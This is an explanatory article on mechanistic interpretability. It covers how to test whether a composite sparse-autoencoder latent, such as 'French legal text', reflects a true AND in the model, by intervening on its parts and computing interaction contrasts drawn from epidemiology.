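# Testing whether a sparse-autoencoder latent is a true AND by intervening on its component features

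## Composite latents and why their parts must be tested

For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. To work out what these numbers represent, interpretability researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Many latents have a simple description, such as "French text". Others are composite, meaning they fire only when two simpler features occur together, as in "French legal text". A composite latent may mark a place where the model itself combines the two features, or it may be a by-product of the SAE's training. To find out which, a researcher has to switch the simpler features on and off inside the model, separately and together.

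### What a sparse autoencoder does

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, so the more strongly French a text is, the further its activation lies along the "French" direction. Models appear to represent far more features than their activations have dimensions. They can do this because only a few features are present at any moment, so the directions can overlap a little without much confusion. This overlapping storage, called superposition, makes single neurons hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

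Their remedy was an SAE, which approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i (a vector of length one), and fᵢ is how strongly that latent fires. The encoder computes each fᵢ by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a bias and replacing any negative result with zero. The decoder then adds up the directions, each scaled by its fᵢ, and the offset b. Training reduces both the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between x and its approximation, and a sparsity penalty, which in the classic design is a constant λ times the sum of all the fᵢ. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead cap how many latents may fire. The SAE's L0 is the average number of latents that fire.

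This training does not use any information about what the model later does with x. Bricken and colleagues noted that a latent's downstream effects can therefore serve as a separate check on it. Researchers run such checks by intervening partway through the model's computation, and three kinds of intervention are common. Ablation removes a feature's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on another input. An interchange intervention is a patch meant to set one named variable in a researcher's proposed causal model to the value that variable has on another input.

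### How two features end up in one latent

The sparsity penalty can favor composite latents. Till (2024) gave an early version of this argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*. Suppose features A and B are both present at strength 1, along perpendicular directions. An SAE with one latent for each must fire both, for a total activation of 2. An SAE with a latent pointing halfway between the two directions can fire that one alone, at √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, but the combined latent incurs a lower sparsity penalty, provided that the encoder also keeps the two single latents from firing. Till's example was a latent that Bricken and colleagues had found for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which he suspected of combining two features, "the" and "mathematical prose". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)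 gives a more visual example, a latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on data whose true features were known. The data had two sets of two features, which we can picture as two colours and two shapes. Every data point had exactly one colour and one shape, and all four pairs were equally common. They trained a tiny model to compress this data into two dimensions, then trained SAEs on the result. The SAEs mostly found the pairs. In the first experiment, where colour and shape always had the same strength, only one of five training runs recovered any of the original features. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs found the pairs even more cleanly, across almost all the learning rates and penalties the team tried.

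A commenter on the post, Lawrence, objected that the first two datasets had been built to give this result. The data's main axes ran along the diagonals, at 45 degrees to the features the experimenters intended, so an SAE that found the diagonals was describing its data correctly. Anders agreed and wrote that the true features of the first dataset were "not the ones that I wanted them to be".

In a third dataset, 75% of the points contained a colour or a shape alone. More runs found the original features there, though far from all. This result is weaker evidence about the penalty than it seems, because the penalty favours the right answer on this dataset. With four latents, perfect reconstruction and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty per data point is about 0.63 for separate latents and about 0.77 for combined ones. The runs that missed the original features probably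 got stuck in training. Till suggested something similar about the first experiment.

So the incentive to combine features exists only under some conditions. It also weakens when many features are present at once, as Apollo Research (2025) conceded in the discussion below the post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Suppose there are two groups of nine features, with three from each group present at a time. Separate latents need 18 dictionary entries, of which 6 fire. Latents for pairs, with one feature from each group, need 81 entries, of which 9 fire, so the dictionary of separate features is sparser in this case.

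One related effect, absorption, happens when one feature occurs only alongside another, as "the word *short*" occurs only with "starts with S". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built a toy setting with four features, in which one feature, present 5% of the time, occurred only alongside another, present 25% of the time. The SAE's latent for the rarer feature wrote both features' directions, and the latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. They found the same effect in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, where a latent that otherwise tracked "starts with S" did not fire on "short". Ablating the SAE's "short" latent on that word made the model worse at naming the first letter, and the harm disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent.

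Hedging comes from the other part of the training objective, the reconstruction error, and it gets worse as the SAE gets smaller. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with just one latent on two features. The second feature occurred only when the first did, and in a fifth of those cases. The latent mixed in the second feature at about a quarter of the strength of the first, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not help. Similar mixing probably affects SAEs in everyday use, since *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an SAE mixes correlated features when its L0 is too low, and that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

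In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a larger SAE would largely solve the problem of composite latents, if its sparsity is right. They compare a composite latent to the word "sidewalktree", coined by someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. The word saves space in a small vocabulary but is awkward when a tree appears alone. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. In one with 2,048 latents, the latent for words beginning with "ab" was a blend of 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a". In the largest, "a" and "ab" had separate latents. These two latents are pure partly by definition, because the largest SAE's latents served as stand-ins for the true features. But the overlap between the directions of such related latents also fell, from a median cosine similarity of 0.144 at about 32,000 latents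 to 0.008 at the largest size, which the definition does not guarantee. The predictions have not yet been tested on the activations that pass between a language model's layers. Even under the theory, no SAE can separate two features that always occur together in the training data.

Another approach is to penalize latents during training if they decompose into other latents. *MetaSAEs* (2026) does this and reports latents that fire together less often and are easier to describe, with about 9% more reconstruction error.

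An SAE can also keep the parts in separate latents, so that a combination appears as several latents firing together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, found that most latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B fire independently, but a small fraction form clusters whose latents fire together more often than chance predicts. In one cluster, one latent marked the day of the week and another marked whether the token contained a space. The clusters were smaller and rarer in wider SAEs.

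The latents that fire on a combination are not always the pooled latents for its parts. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents that fire on a noun with those that fire on the same noun after an adjective, as in "yellow shovel". Typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents stopped firing, and the share grew with more adjectives. Absorption does not explain all of this, since SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed the same pattern. So if the "French" latent does not fire on a French contract, we can infer little about whether the model still represents the text as French.

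### Three accounts of one latent

As an invented example, suppose an SAE has a latent that fires only on French legal text. Part A is "French" and part B is "legal". We need a readout, a number that measures how the model responds to these parts. Language models give each possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Our readout is the logit of a French legal term, such as *pourvoi* (an appeal to a high court), minus the logit of an ordinary French word, such as *maison* (house). The subtraction cancels any effect that raises the logits of all French words equally.

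The model may compute "French AND legal" and use the result. In that case, some component becomes active only on French legal text, for instance a neuron with a threshold that neither property reaches alone. Later layers respond to that component by boosting *pourvoi* beyond what the two properties contribute separately.

Alternatively, the model may not represent the AND at all. Its activation on a French contract may just be the sum of the French direction and the legal direction, each of which affects the output separately. The SAE would then have merged the two because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. A threshold in the SAE's encoder is enough to make the merged latent fire only on French legal text, so the SAE would be computing an AND that the model does not.

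A third possibility is that the model represents the conjunction but nothing downstream uses it. The Apollo Research post gives the example of ten neurons that together approximate x². The next layer reads one direction in the space of those ten neurons, and the other nine are by-products of the computation. An SAE trained on the neurons gets no information about which direction the next layer reads. A conjunction could likewise be a by-product of computing something else.

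Real cases can fall in between. A model might add French and legal, and also give the pair a small bonus.

The difference matters when someone intervenes on the latent. Suppose they subtract its contribution to suppress French legal language. If the latent represents a merged sum, the subtraction also removes some of the model's information that the text is French and some of its information that the text is legal. These side effects may be larger than the intended effect.

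### Why watching the latent fire is not enough

The usual way to interpret a latent is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what they share. For the invented latent, these would be French statutes, judgments and contracts under all three accounts. Till made the general point that a latent for a combination gets a sensible description that does not reveal it is a combination. Collecting more text does not help, because the latent fires on the same texts under every account, and the accounts differ in what the model does.

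A sensible description of a latent proves little. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) shows that SAEs can find describable latents in a model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so the order in those latents must come from something other than learned computation, such as the text itself. The Apollo Research post similarly distinguishes features of the activations, which summarise the statistics of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the model uses in its own computations. An SAE trained on one layer learns only from that layer's activations. The two measures behind the *MetaSAEs* result, co-occurrence and ease of description, have the same limit. They may show that a dictionary is tidier, but not whether the model uses its latents.

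If the French legal latent's decoder direction lies halfway between "French" and "legal", that doesn't show the latent is only their sum. A genuine conjunction never occurs without its parts, which is the condition that produces absorption. A latent for a conjunction that the model really computes could therefore absorb the French and legal directions as well, and end up pointing largely the same way. The features' effects also need not add up just because the decoder is linear. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make those effects reinforce or suppress one another.

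If the model computes an AND, "red square" must have an effect of its own that "red" and "square" lack. One commenter on the Apollo post thought it didn't matter whether latents are composite. If "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, the commenter argued, their combined effects on later layers should equal the effect of "red", so a composite dictionary misrepresents nothing. This is fair as an account of the combined effects, but it doesn't establish whether "red square" has the additional effect that an AND requires.

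Ordinary text is poor evidence of whether a latent is a true AND. French legal documents differ from French recipes in sentence length, formality, layout and other respects, any of which might change the readout. Intervening inside the model reduces this problem, because a researcher can hold the text fixed and change one part at a time, testing French without legal, legal without French, both, and neither. The researcher then measures the interaction contrast, which is the amount by which the effect of the two parts together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

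## Four outcomes and what an AND, an OR and a sum predict

A researcher can run the model four times on the same text, once for each on/off combination of parts A and B. The readouts are the four outcomes: Y00 with neither part on, Y10 with only A, Y01 with only B, and Y11 with both. In the French legal example, Y10 is the logit difference between *pourvoi* and *maison* with French on and legal off. If we assume for now that the switching works perfectly, we only need to work out which sets of four numbers point to an AND.

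### The interaction contrast and the interaction share

Starting from a run with neither part, adding A changes the readout by Y10 - Y00, adding B changes it by Y01 - Y00, and adding both changes it by Y11 - Y00. If the parts merely add up, the joint change equals the sum of the two single changes. The interaction contrast is the difference between them:

(Y11 - Y00) - (Y10 - Y00) - (Y01 - Y00) = Y11 - Y10 - Y01 + Y00

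The same formula, regrouped as (Y11 - Y01) - (Y10 - Y00), is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. If the contrast is zero, A has the same effect with or without B, and B has the same effect with or without A.

The formula is standard in epidemiology, where the parts are exposures and the readout is the risk of a disease. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies it to data on smoking and asbestos. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos and 4.50% for people with both. The contrast is positive, at 2.99 percentage points, so the effects are superadditive. They would be subadditive if it were negative.

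Dividing the contrast by the joint effect, Y11 - Y00, gives the interaction share. For the cancer data it is 2.99 / 4.39, or 0.68, so about two thirds of the extra risk in people with both exposures goes beyond what the two exposures add separately. For a readout that can only be 0 or 1, or that rises by half for each part in the case of a sum, the familiar rules give these values:

| Rule | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | Contrast | Share |
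|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| Sum of A and B | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, whatever B is | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A XOR B (exactly one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | -2 | undefined |

The share is undefined for XOR because the readout with both parts equals the readout with neither, so the formula would divide by zero. When the joint effect is small but not zero, a little noise can change the share a lot.

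The share can also exceed 1. The outcomes 0, -1, -1, 1 give a share of 3, because each part alone lowers the readout. A share of exactly 1 does not guarantee an AND, because the share is 1 whenever the two single effects cancel. For example, the outcomes 0, 1, -1, 1 give a share of 1, even though A alone has the full effect. A share of 0 fits both a sum and a latent that responds to only one of its supposed parts. Researchers should report the four outcomes as well as the share, because all of these cases are obvious from the outcomes.

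Two hypothetical models respond to French legal text. One computes something close to an AND of "is French" and "is legal", and the other adds the two properties.

| Model | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | Contrast | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.87 |
| Additive | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

In the conjunctive model, French alone adds 0.2 to the readout and legal alone adds 0.1. Together they add 2.3, of which 2.0 appears only when both are present. In the additive model, French alone adds 1.2 and legal alone adds 1.1, which sum to the full 2.3.

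Both models go from 0.1 with neither part to 2.4 with both, so an experiment that only switched the two parts together would measure an effect of 2.3 in each model and could not distinguish them. Ablating a merged latent removes both parts at once, so a large effect on *pourvoi* is no evidence of an AND. That evidence has to come from the two middle runs, where only one part is present.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the logit difference as a readout partly because a language model's components add their outputs together, and the logit difference is roughly a linear function of that total. A component can raise the logit difference by 1 regardless of what the other components do, whereas its effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting probability. Two parts that the model adds should therefore give a contrast near zero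 on the logit difference, although the output scale can still create an interaction where the model has none, as a later section explains.

### Adding the parts and removing them

An AND can look superadditive or subadditive, depending on where the experiment starts. This is easy to get wrong because many experiments ablate parts from a working model instead of adding them to a run that lacks them.

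In the conjunctive model, the AND is superadditive when its parts are added and subadditive when they are ablated. From a run with neither part, adding French raises the readout by 0.2, adding legal raises it by 0.1, and adding both raises it by 2.3. From a run with both parts, ablating French lowers the readout from 2.4 to 0.2, a drop of 2.2. Ablating legal lowers it to 0.3, a drop of 2.1, and ablating both lowers it by 2.3. The single drops add up to 4.3, far more than the joint drop. This is because ablating either part already breaks the conjunction, so ablating the other lowers the readout only slightly more.

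The table below adds a third invented model, close to an OR, whose four outcomes are 0.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4.

| Model | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from both | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Additive | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| OR-like | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The algebra is short. The joint loss minus the two single losses is

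(Y11 - Y00) - (Y11 - Y01) - (Y11 - Y10) = -(Y11 - Y10 - Y01 + Y00)

which is the interaction contrast with its sign reversed. The contrast itself has not changed, since it uses the same four outcomes in both experiments. Only the words "superadditive" and "subadditive" have traded places. So a researcher who finds that two ablations together cost less than the sum of their separate costs, and concludes that the parts are redundant, has the inference backwards. Redundant parts behave like the OR-like model, where either ablation alone costs almost nothing and the two together cost a great deal.

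Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for activation patching. They use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, so denoising one part is a comparison with Y00. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary, so noising one part is a comparison with Y11.

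They then imagine a component C that computes A AND B and feeds the output. Denoising only A or only B doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other input is still corrupted. Denoising C does restore it, and noising any of the three breaks it. If C computes A OR B instead, denoising either input restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no effect because the other still suffices.

Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the word embeddings, but denoising identifies only the neuron. They suggest also using corrupted prompts that replace only "Nobel" or only "Peace". Together with the original and random-word prompts,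 these give all four outcomes: both words, neither, and each alone.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the asymmetry to sort a model's internal connections. They search twice for the connections that matter to a task, once by noising and once by denoising. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR, and one found by both belongs to a sum, which they call an ADDER. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often linked paths for different functions that the task required. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) sorts connections by the same rule.

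The rule takes little compute, but it is cruder than the interaction contrast. Each search needs a threshold for which effects to keep, and the result can depend on that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 for the noising search and 1.5 for the denoising search. In the additive model, removing French lowers the output by 1.2 and removing legal lowers it by 1.1, so the noising search keeps both connections. Adding either feature raises the output by the same amount, so the denoising search drops both. The rule then gives an AND even though the contrast is exactly zero. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem and introduce a score for checking that the two searches are on the same scale.

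The rule also does not identify which other connection a member of the AND group depends on. A search that tests one connection at a time keeps all the others clean when noising and corrupted when denoising, so it shows only that some other connection must be intact. To show that the French feature depends on the legal feature in particular, a researcher has to vary those two and hold everything else fixed. Even then, the relationship may not be an AND, because a chain in which A acts through B also breaks when either is missing.

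### Why a positive contrast is weaker than an AND

A positive contrast shows that the two parts together do more than the sum of their separate effects, but an AND requires more than that. Suppose the four outcomes are 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 2.4. The contrast is 0.8 and the share is 0.35, so the model mostly adds the effects of French and legal, with a bonus when both are present. The bonus is a real interaction and matters for predicting the model's behaviour, but a latent with this profile is closer to a sum than to an AND.

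When the outcome is all-or-nothing, such as whether a latent fires or whether *pourvoi* is the model's top choice, a positive contrast isn't enough to identify an AND. Four outcomes that can each be 0 or 1 make sixteen possible patterns. The contrast is zero in six of them, negative in five and positive in five, and only one of the five positive patterns is the AND.

One of the others is "fires unless A occurs without B", whose outcomes, in the order Y00, Y10, Y01, Y11, are 1, 0, 1, 1. Such a latent would fire on English recipes, English contracts and French contracts, but not on French text that is not legal. It is not a detector of French legal text, yet its contrast is 1 - 0 - 1 + 1 = 1, the same as for a perfect AND.

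Epidemiologists met this problem long before interpretability researchers did. *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) points out that two causes can interact statistically without any mechanism that involves both. To define such a mechanism, the paper builds on Rothman's 1976 model, in which a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome, all of them necessary to the set. A disease may have several sufficient causes. Two factors have a sufficient-cause interaction if every way of dividing the outcome into sufficient causes includes at least one that contains both factors.

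*General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) shows that, for two factors, the interaction exists exactly when some individual would have the outcome with both factors but not with either one alone. In the notation used here, Y11 is 1 and Y10 and Y01 are 0 for that individual.

An epidemiologist cannot see this pattern directly and has to infer it from averages. A test for doing so existed early on, but it assumed that neither factor ever prevents the outcome. VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions*, set out tests both with and without that assumption. Let each Y now stand for the fraction of individuals, or of prompts, that have the outcome. Without the assumption, the test is

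Y11 - Y10 - Y01 > 0

If no prompt has the pattern, then every prompt with Y11 = 1 also has Y10 = 1 or Y01 = 1. Y11 is therefore at most Y10 + Y01 for each prompt, and the same holds for the averages. So if the average of Y11 exceeds the sum of the averages of Y10 and Y01, at least one prompt has the pattern.

If neither part ever prevents the outcome, a positive interaction contrast is enough:

Y11 - Y10 - Y01 + Y00 > 0

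Under this assumption, adding a part can turn the outcome on but never off, which leaves only six of the sixteen patterns. The outcome never occurs, always occurs, follows A, follows B, occurs when either part is present (OR), or occurs only when both are (AND). The contrast is 0 for the first four, -1 for the OR and 1 for the AND, so a positive average requires at least one AND.

The counterexample, "fires unless A occurs without B", violates the assumption because switching on A when B is absent turns the latent off. The test that omits Y00 avoids the false positive, since 1 - 0 - 1 = 0.

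That test also has a gap, because it doesn't constrain Y00. A latent that fires when both parts are present or both are absent has the outcomes 1, 0, 0, 1 and still passes. Geneticists who study pairs of genes often want the stricter pattern 0, 0, 0, 1, which they call compositional epistasis. VanderWeele and Richardson also give a condition for this pattern. It subtracts Y00, whereas the interaction contrast adds it.

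| Condition on the averages | Assumption | Pattern that some prompt must have |
|---|---|---|
| Y11 - Y10 - Y01 + Y00 > 0 | Neither part ever prevents the outcome | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Y11 - Y10 - Y01 > 0 | None | 0, 0, 0, 1 or 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Y11 - Y10 - Y01 - Y00 > 0 | None | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

These quantities are also minimum frequencies. Suppose a latent fires on 5% of prompts with neither part, 20% with French only, 15% with legal only and 60% with both. Without any assumptions, at least 60 - 20 - 15 - 5 = 20% of the prompts have the pattern 0, 0, 0, 1. If neither part ever prevents firing, the minimum rises to the full contrast, 60 - 20 - 15 + 5 = 30%.

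*Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction* (Berzuini and Dawid, 2013) illustrates why superadditivity is a sign of a shared mechanism, even when outcomes depend on chance. Two players each try to knock down their own pin, and the outcome is positive if at least one pin falls. A bigger ball improves only the chance of the player who uses it. Suppose that neither player ever succeeds with a small ball, and that with a big ball their chances are 50% and 40%. If both have big balls, the chance that both miss is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance of a positive outcome is 70%. The contrast is 0.7 - 0.5 - 0.4 + 0 = -0.2. Causes that work independently are subadditive because they sometimes both succeed, which still counts as only one positive outcome. If neither part ever lowers the chance of the outcome, a positive contrast means that one part has made the other more effective.

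The conditions that drop or subtract Y00 make sense only for outcomes of 0 or 1, or for fractions of such outcomes. They do not apply to a logit difference, because its zero point has no special meaning. In the conjunctive model, Y11 - Y10 - Y01 is 1.9. If the researcher had compared *pourvoi* with a rarer French word, all four readouts might have been higher by 3, and the same expression would have been -1.1. The interaction contrast would still have been 2.0, because a constant added to all four outcomes cancels. To use the stricter conditions, a researcher must first turn the readout into a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the latent fires.

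### Counting prompts instead of averaging

A patient either smoked or did not, and nobody can rerun the patient's life with the other choice, so we observe only one of the four outcomes for each person. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it is the reason for the conditions on averages. Even a perfect randomised trial yields only four averages, which many different mixtures of people could produce. Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, notes that this makes the quantities in Rothman's model mathematically impossible to estimate, and derives upper and lower bounds for them instead.

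With a neural network, a researcher can avoid this problem by running the same prompt through the same weights four times, with a different setting of the parts each time, and recording every outcome. The researcher can then count the prompts with the pattern 0, 0, 0, 1 directly. The researcher can also check the assumption that neither part ever prevents the outcome, since a single prompt on which adding a part turns the latent off refutes it. This assumption is demanding for a medical study because, as VanderWeele and Richardson stress, it has to hold for every individual, and an average effect in the right direction is not enough.

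The four outcomes for each prompt can distinguish latents whose average outcomes are identical. Suppose a latent responds to French legal text as an AND on half the prompts and as an OR on the other half. Its average outcomes are 0, ½, ½ and 1, the same as those of a plain sum, and its average contrast is zero. The averages are also the same for a latent that follows only French on half the prompts and only legal on the other half, and for a latent to which French and legal each contribute ½ on every prompt.

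The same advice applies to a graded readout such as the logit difference. An average contrast of 1.0 may come from a contrast of 1.0 on every prompt, or from a contrast of 2.0 on half of them and zero on the rest. The second pattern would suggest that the model computes the conjunction only in some contexts, perhaps in contracts but not in court judgments. Plotting the contrast for each prompt will reveal this.

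### An OR is an AND of absences

"French or legal" is true unless the text is both not French and not legal. An OR of A and B is therefore the negation of an AND of their absences. This is more than a logical curiosity, because networks can build an OR this way. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the formula

1 - ReLU(1 - x - y)

for two inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1. ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If both inputs are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the formula gives 0. If either input is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the formula gives 1. The unit inside the formula is thus active only when both inputs are absent, and the network subtracts it from a constant. An AND needs only a small change, to ReLU(x + y - 1).

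The same work builds a tiny model around this OR and applies three automated methods for finding the components that matter. The methods start from a run in which both inputs are 1 and use zero activations as the corrupted values. Two of the methods find only one input each, and the third finds neither. Noising again misses inputs because removing just one input to an OR doesn't change its output when the other is still 1.

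The sign of the contrast depends on what counts as "present". Relabelling one part, for example so that B means "not legal", flips the sign. Relabelling both parts flips it twice, leaving it unchanged. Reversing the readout, so that 1 means the latent is inactive, also flips the sign. An OR has a contrast of -1, so relabelling both parts and reversing the readout gives it a contrast of 1 and a share of 1. Berzuini and Dawid use the reversed readout to handle antagonism, where two causes have less effect together than their separate effects would suggest.

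An AND can therefore have a negative contrast. For example, a latent for French text that is not legal has outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and a contrast of -1, the same as an OR, but it is a conjunction of "French" and "not legal". A researcher can recognise it from the four outcomes because the one with French alone differs from the other three. It is better to fix the labels "present" and "absent" before the experiment, so that they aren't chosen to suit the result. In an SAE, the obvious convention is to count a part as present when its latent fires, since most latents are inactive on most text.

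The freedom to relabel also limits what we can infer about the mechanism from the pattern 0, 0, 0, 1. VanderWeele and Richardson describe two gene variants, each of which stops the body from making a particular protein. Either protein is enough to block a certain trait, so the trait appears only in people with both variants. The outcomes match a perfect AND, but nothing in the body combines the two variants to produce the trait. Each variant only removes one of the proteins that would block it. A network could implement "French AND legal" in the same way, with one component that suppresses *pourvoi* unless the text is French and another that suppresses it unless the text is legal. We could predict the model's behaviour by treating it as an AND, but a search for a single component that becomes active on French legal text might find nothing.

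### Latents with three parts

Some composite latents have more than two parts. Let C be "about employment", and imagine a latent that fires on French legal text about employment. There are now eight outcomes, from Y000 with no parts to Y111 with all three. The three-way contrast is the interaction contrast of A and B when C is present minus the same contrast when C is absent:

Y111 - Y110 - Y101 - Y011 + Y100 + Y010 + Y001 - Y000

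The three-way interaction is 1 for an AND of three parts and 0 for a plain sum. It is also 0 if the readout is a sum of separate effects for each pair, such as one for French legal text and another for legal text about employment. A nonzero value therefore means that no sum of single and pair effects explains the readout.

With three parts, however, the sign is an even poorer guide than with two. The three-way contrast of an OR is also 1. When C is present, an OR is already on and the contrast of A and B is 0. When C is absent, the contrast is that of an ordinary OR, -1. Subtracting gives 0 - (-1) = 1. No part ever prevents the outcome here, so the assumption that rescues the two-part test does not help. VanderWeele and Richardson show that the condition which needs no assumption becomes

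Y111 - Y110 - Y101 - Y011 > 0

If none of the parts ever prevents the outcome, the researcher may add back any two of the single-part outcomes, such as Y100 and Y010. An AND of three parts passes the test with a value of 1, with or without these added outcomes. An OR fails both versions, since its value is -2 without them and 0 with them.

The two versions can give different answers on real data. VanderWeele and Richardson use data on bladder cancer in smokers and non-smokers with different variants of two genes. Relative to non-smokers with neither variant, the odds of cancer were 6.3 times as high for smokers with both. They were 2.6, 3.4 and 1.3 times as high for the three groups with two of the factors, and 2.8, 1.1 and 1.1 times as high for the groups with one. If these ratios stand in for risks, as they can for a rare disease, the version without assumptions gives 6.3 - 2.6 - 3.4 -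 1.3 = -1.0, which is no evidence of a three-way mechanism. Adding back 2.8 and 1.1 gives 2.9, which would be evidence if no factor ever protects anyone. The figures are too imprecise to settle whether there is such a mechanism, since the 95% interval around the 6.3 runs from 2.0 to 20.3. For a network, eight runs on each prompt would show how many prompts have an outcome of 1 only when all three parts are present.

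The number of runs doubles with each part, so ten parts would need 1,024 runs per prompt. Researchers will usually test pairs, and they can miss an interaction that depends on a third part they overlooked. If every test prompt is about criminal law, the latent for French legal text about employment does not fire in any of the four runs, and the contrast of French and legal is zero. On prompts about employment, the same two parts give 0, 0, 0, 1. Before concluding that a pair does not interact, a researcher should therefore check that the latent fires on the test prompts when both parts are on.

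## Choosing the parts and switching them on and off

To measure the four outcomes for French legal text, a researcher must first decide which directions in the activations count as "French" and "legal", and what it means to switch each one off. A poor choice can make a sum look like an AND, or hide a real AND.

### Where candidate parts come from

The easiest component features to use are other latents in the same SAE. If it has one latent for French text and another for legal text, the researcher can use their decoder directions. This assumes that both latents still fire on French legal text, which absorption makes doubtful. If the "French" latent doesn't fire there, ablating it changes nothing, and the researcher would conclude that French has no effect even if the model relies on it.

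A smaller SAE trained on the same layer has less room for combinations, so it is more likely to keep the parts separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) matches latents across SAEs of different sizes by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, with a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 Small. Some latents in the larger SAEs passed the cutoff with several latents in a smaller SAE, which suggests that each combines those smaller-SAE latents. But a latent halfway between two perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 0.71 with each, and an even blend of three has 0.58, so this cutoff will miss many composites. Smaller SAEs are also more prone to blending features (hedging), so a supposedly pure part may itself be a blend.

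The same work also breaks latents up directly by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and about four were active for each original latent. The latent for "Albert Einstein" split into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, and German.

This method assumes that a composite's direction is roughly the sum of its parts' directions, so it would miss a conjunction that the model stores along an unrelated direction. It also does not show whether the model computes the parts or the composite first. When a text is about Einstein, the model probably recognises the name and then adds "German", "scientist" and "famous", rather than combining those attributes to identify him. In that case, the meta-latents are consequences of the supposed conjunction, and switching them on would not produce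 it.

Two other methods need labelled text instead of an SAE. A difference of means is the average activation on French text minus the average on other text. This assumes the two sets differ only in language. If most of the French texts are contracts and most of the others are recipes, the "French" direction will also partly represent "legal", so both sets need the same share of legal text. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict from the activations whether a text is French. Using the probe's direction as a part assumes that the model also uses whatever best predicts French.

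### Why a correlated part can do nothing

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a small example in which that last assumption fails. An activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the model's output is the second one. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, and implies that raising this coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1. Because the model does not use the first coordinate, the output does not change.

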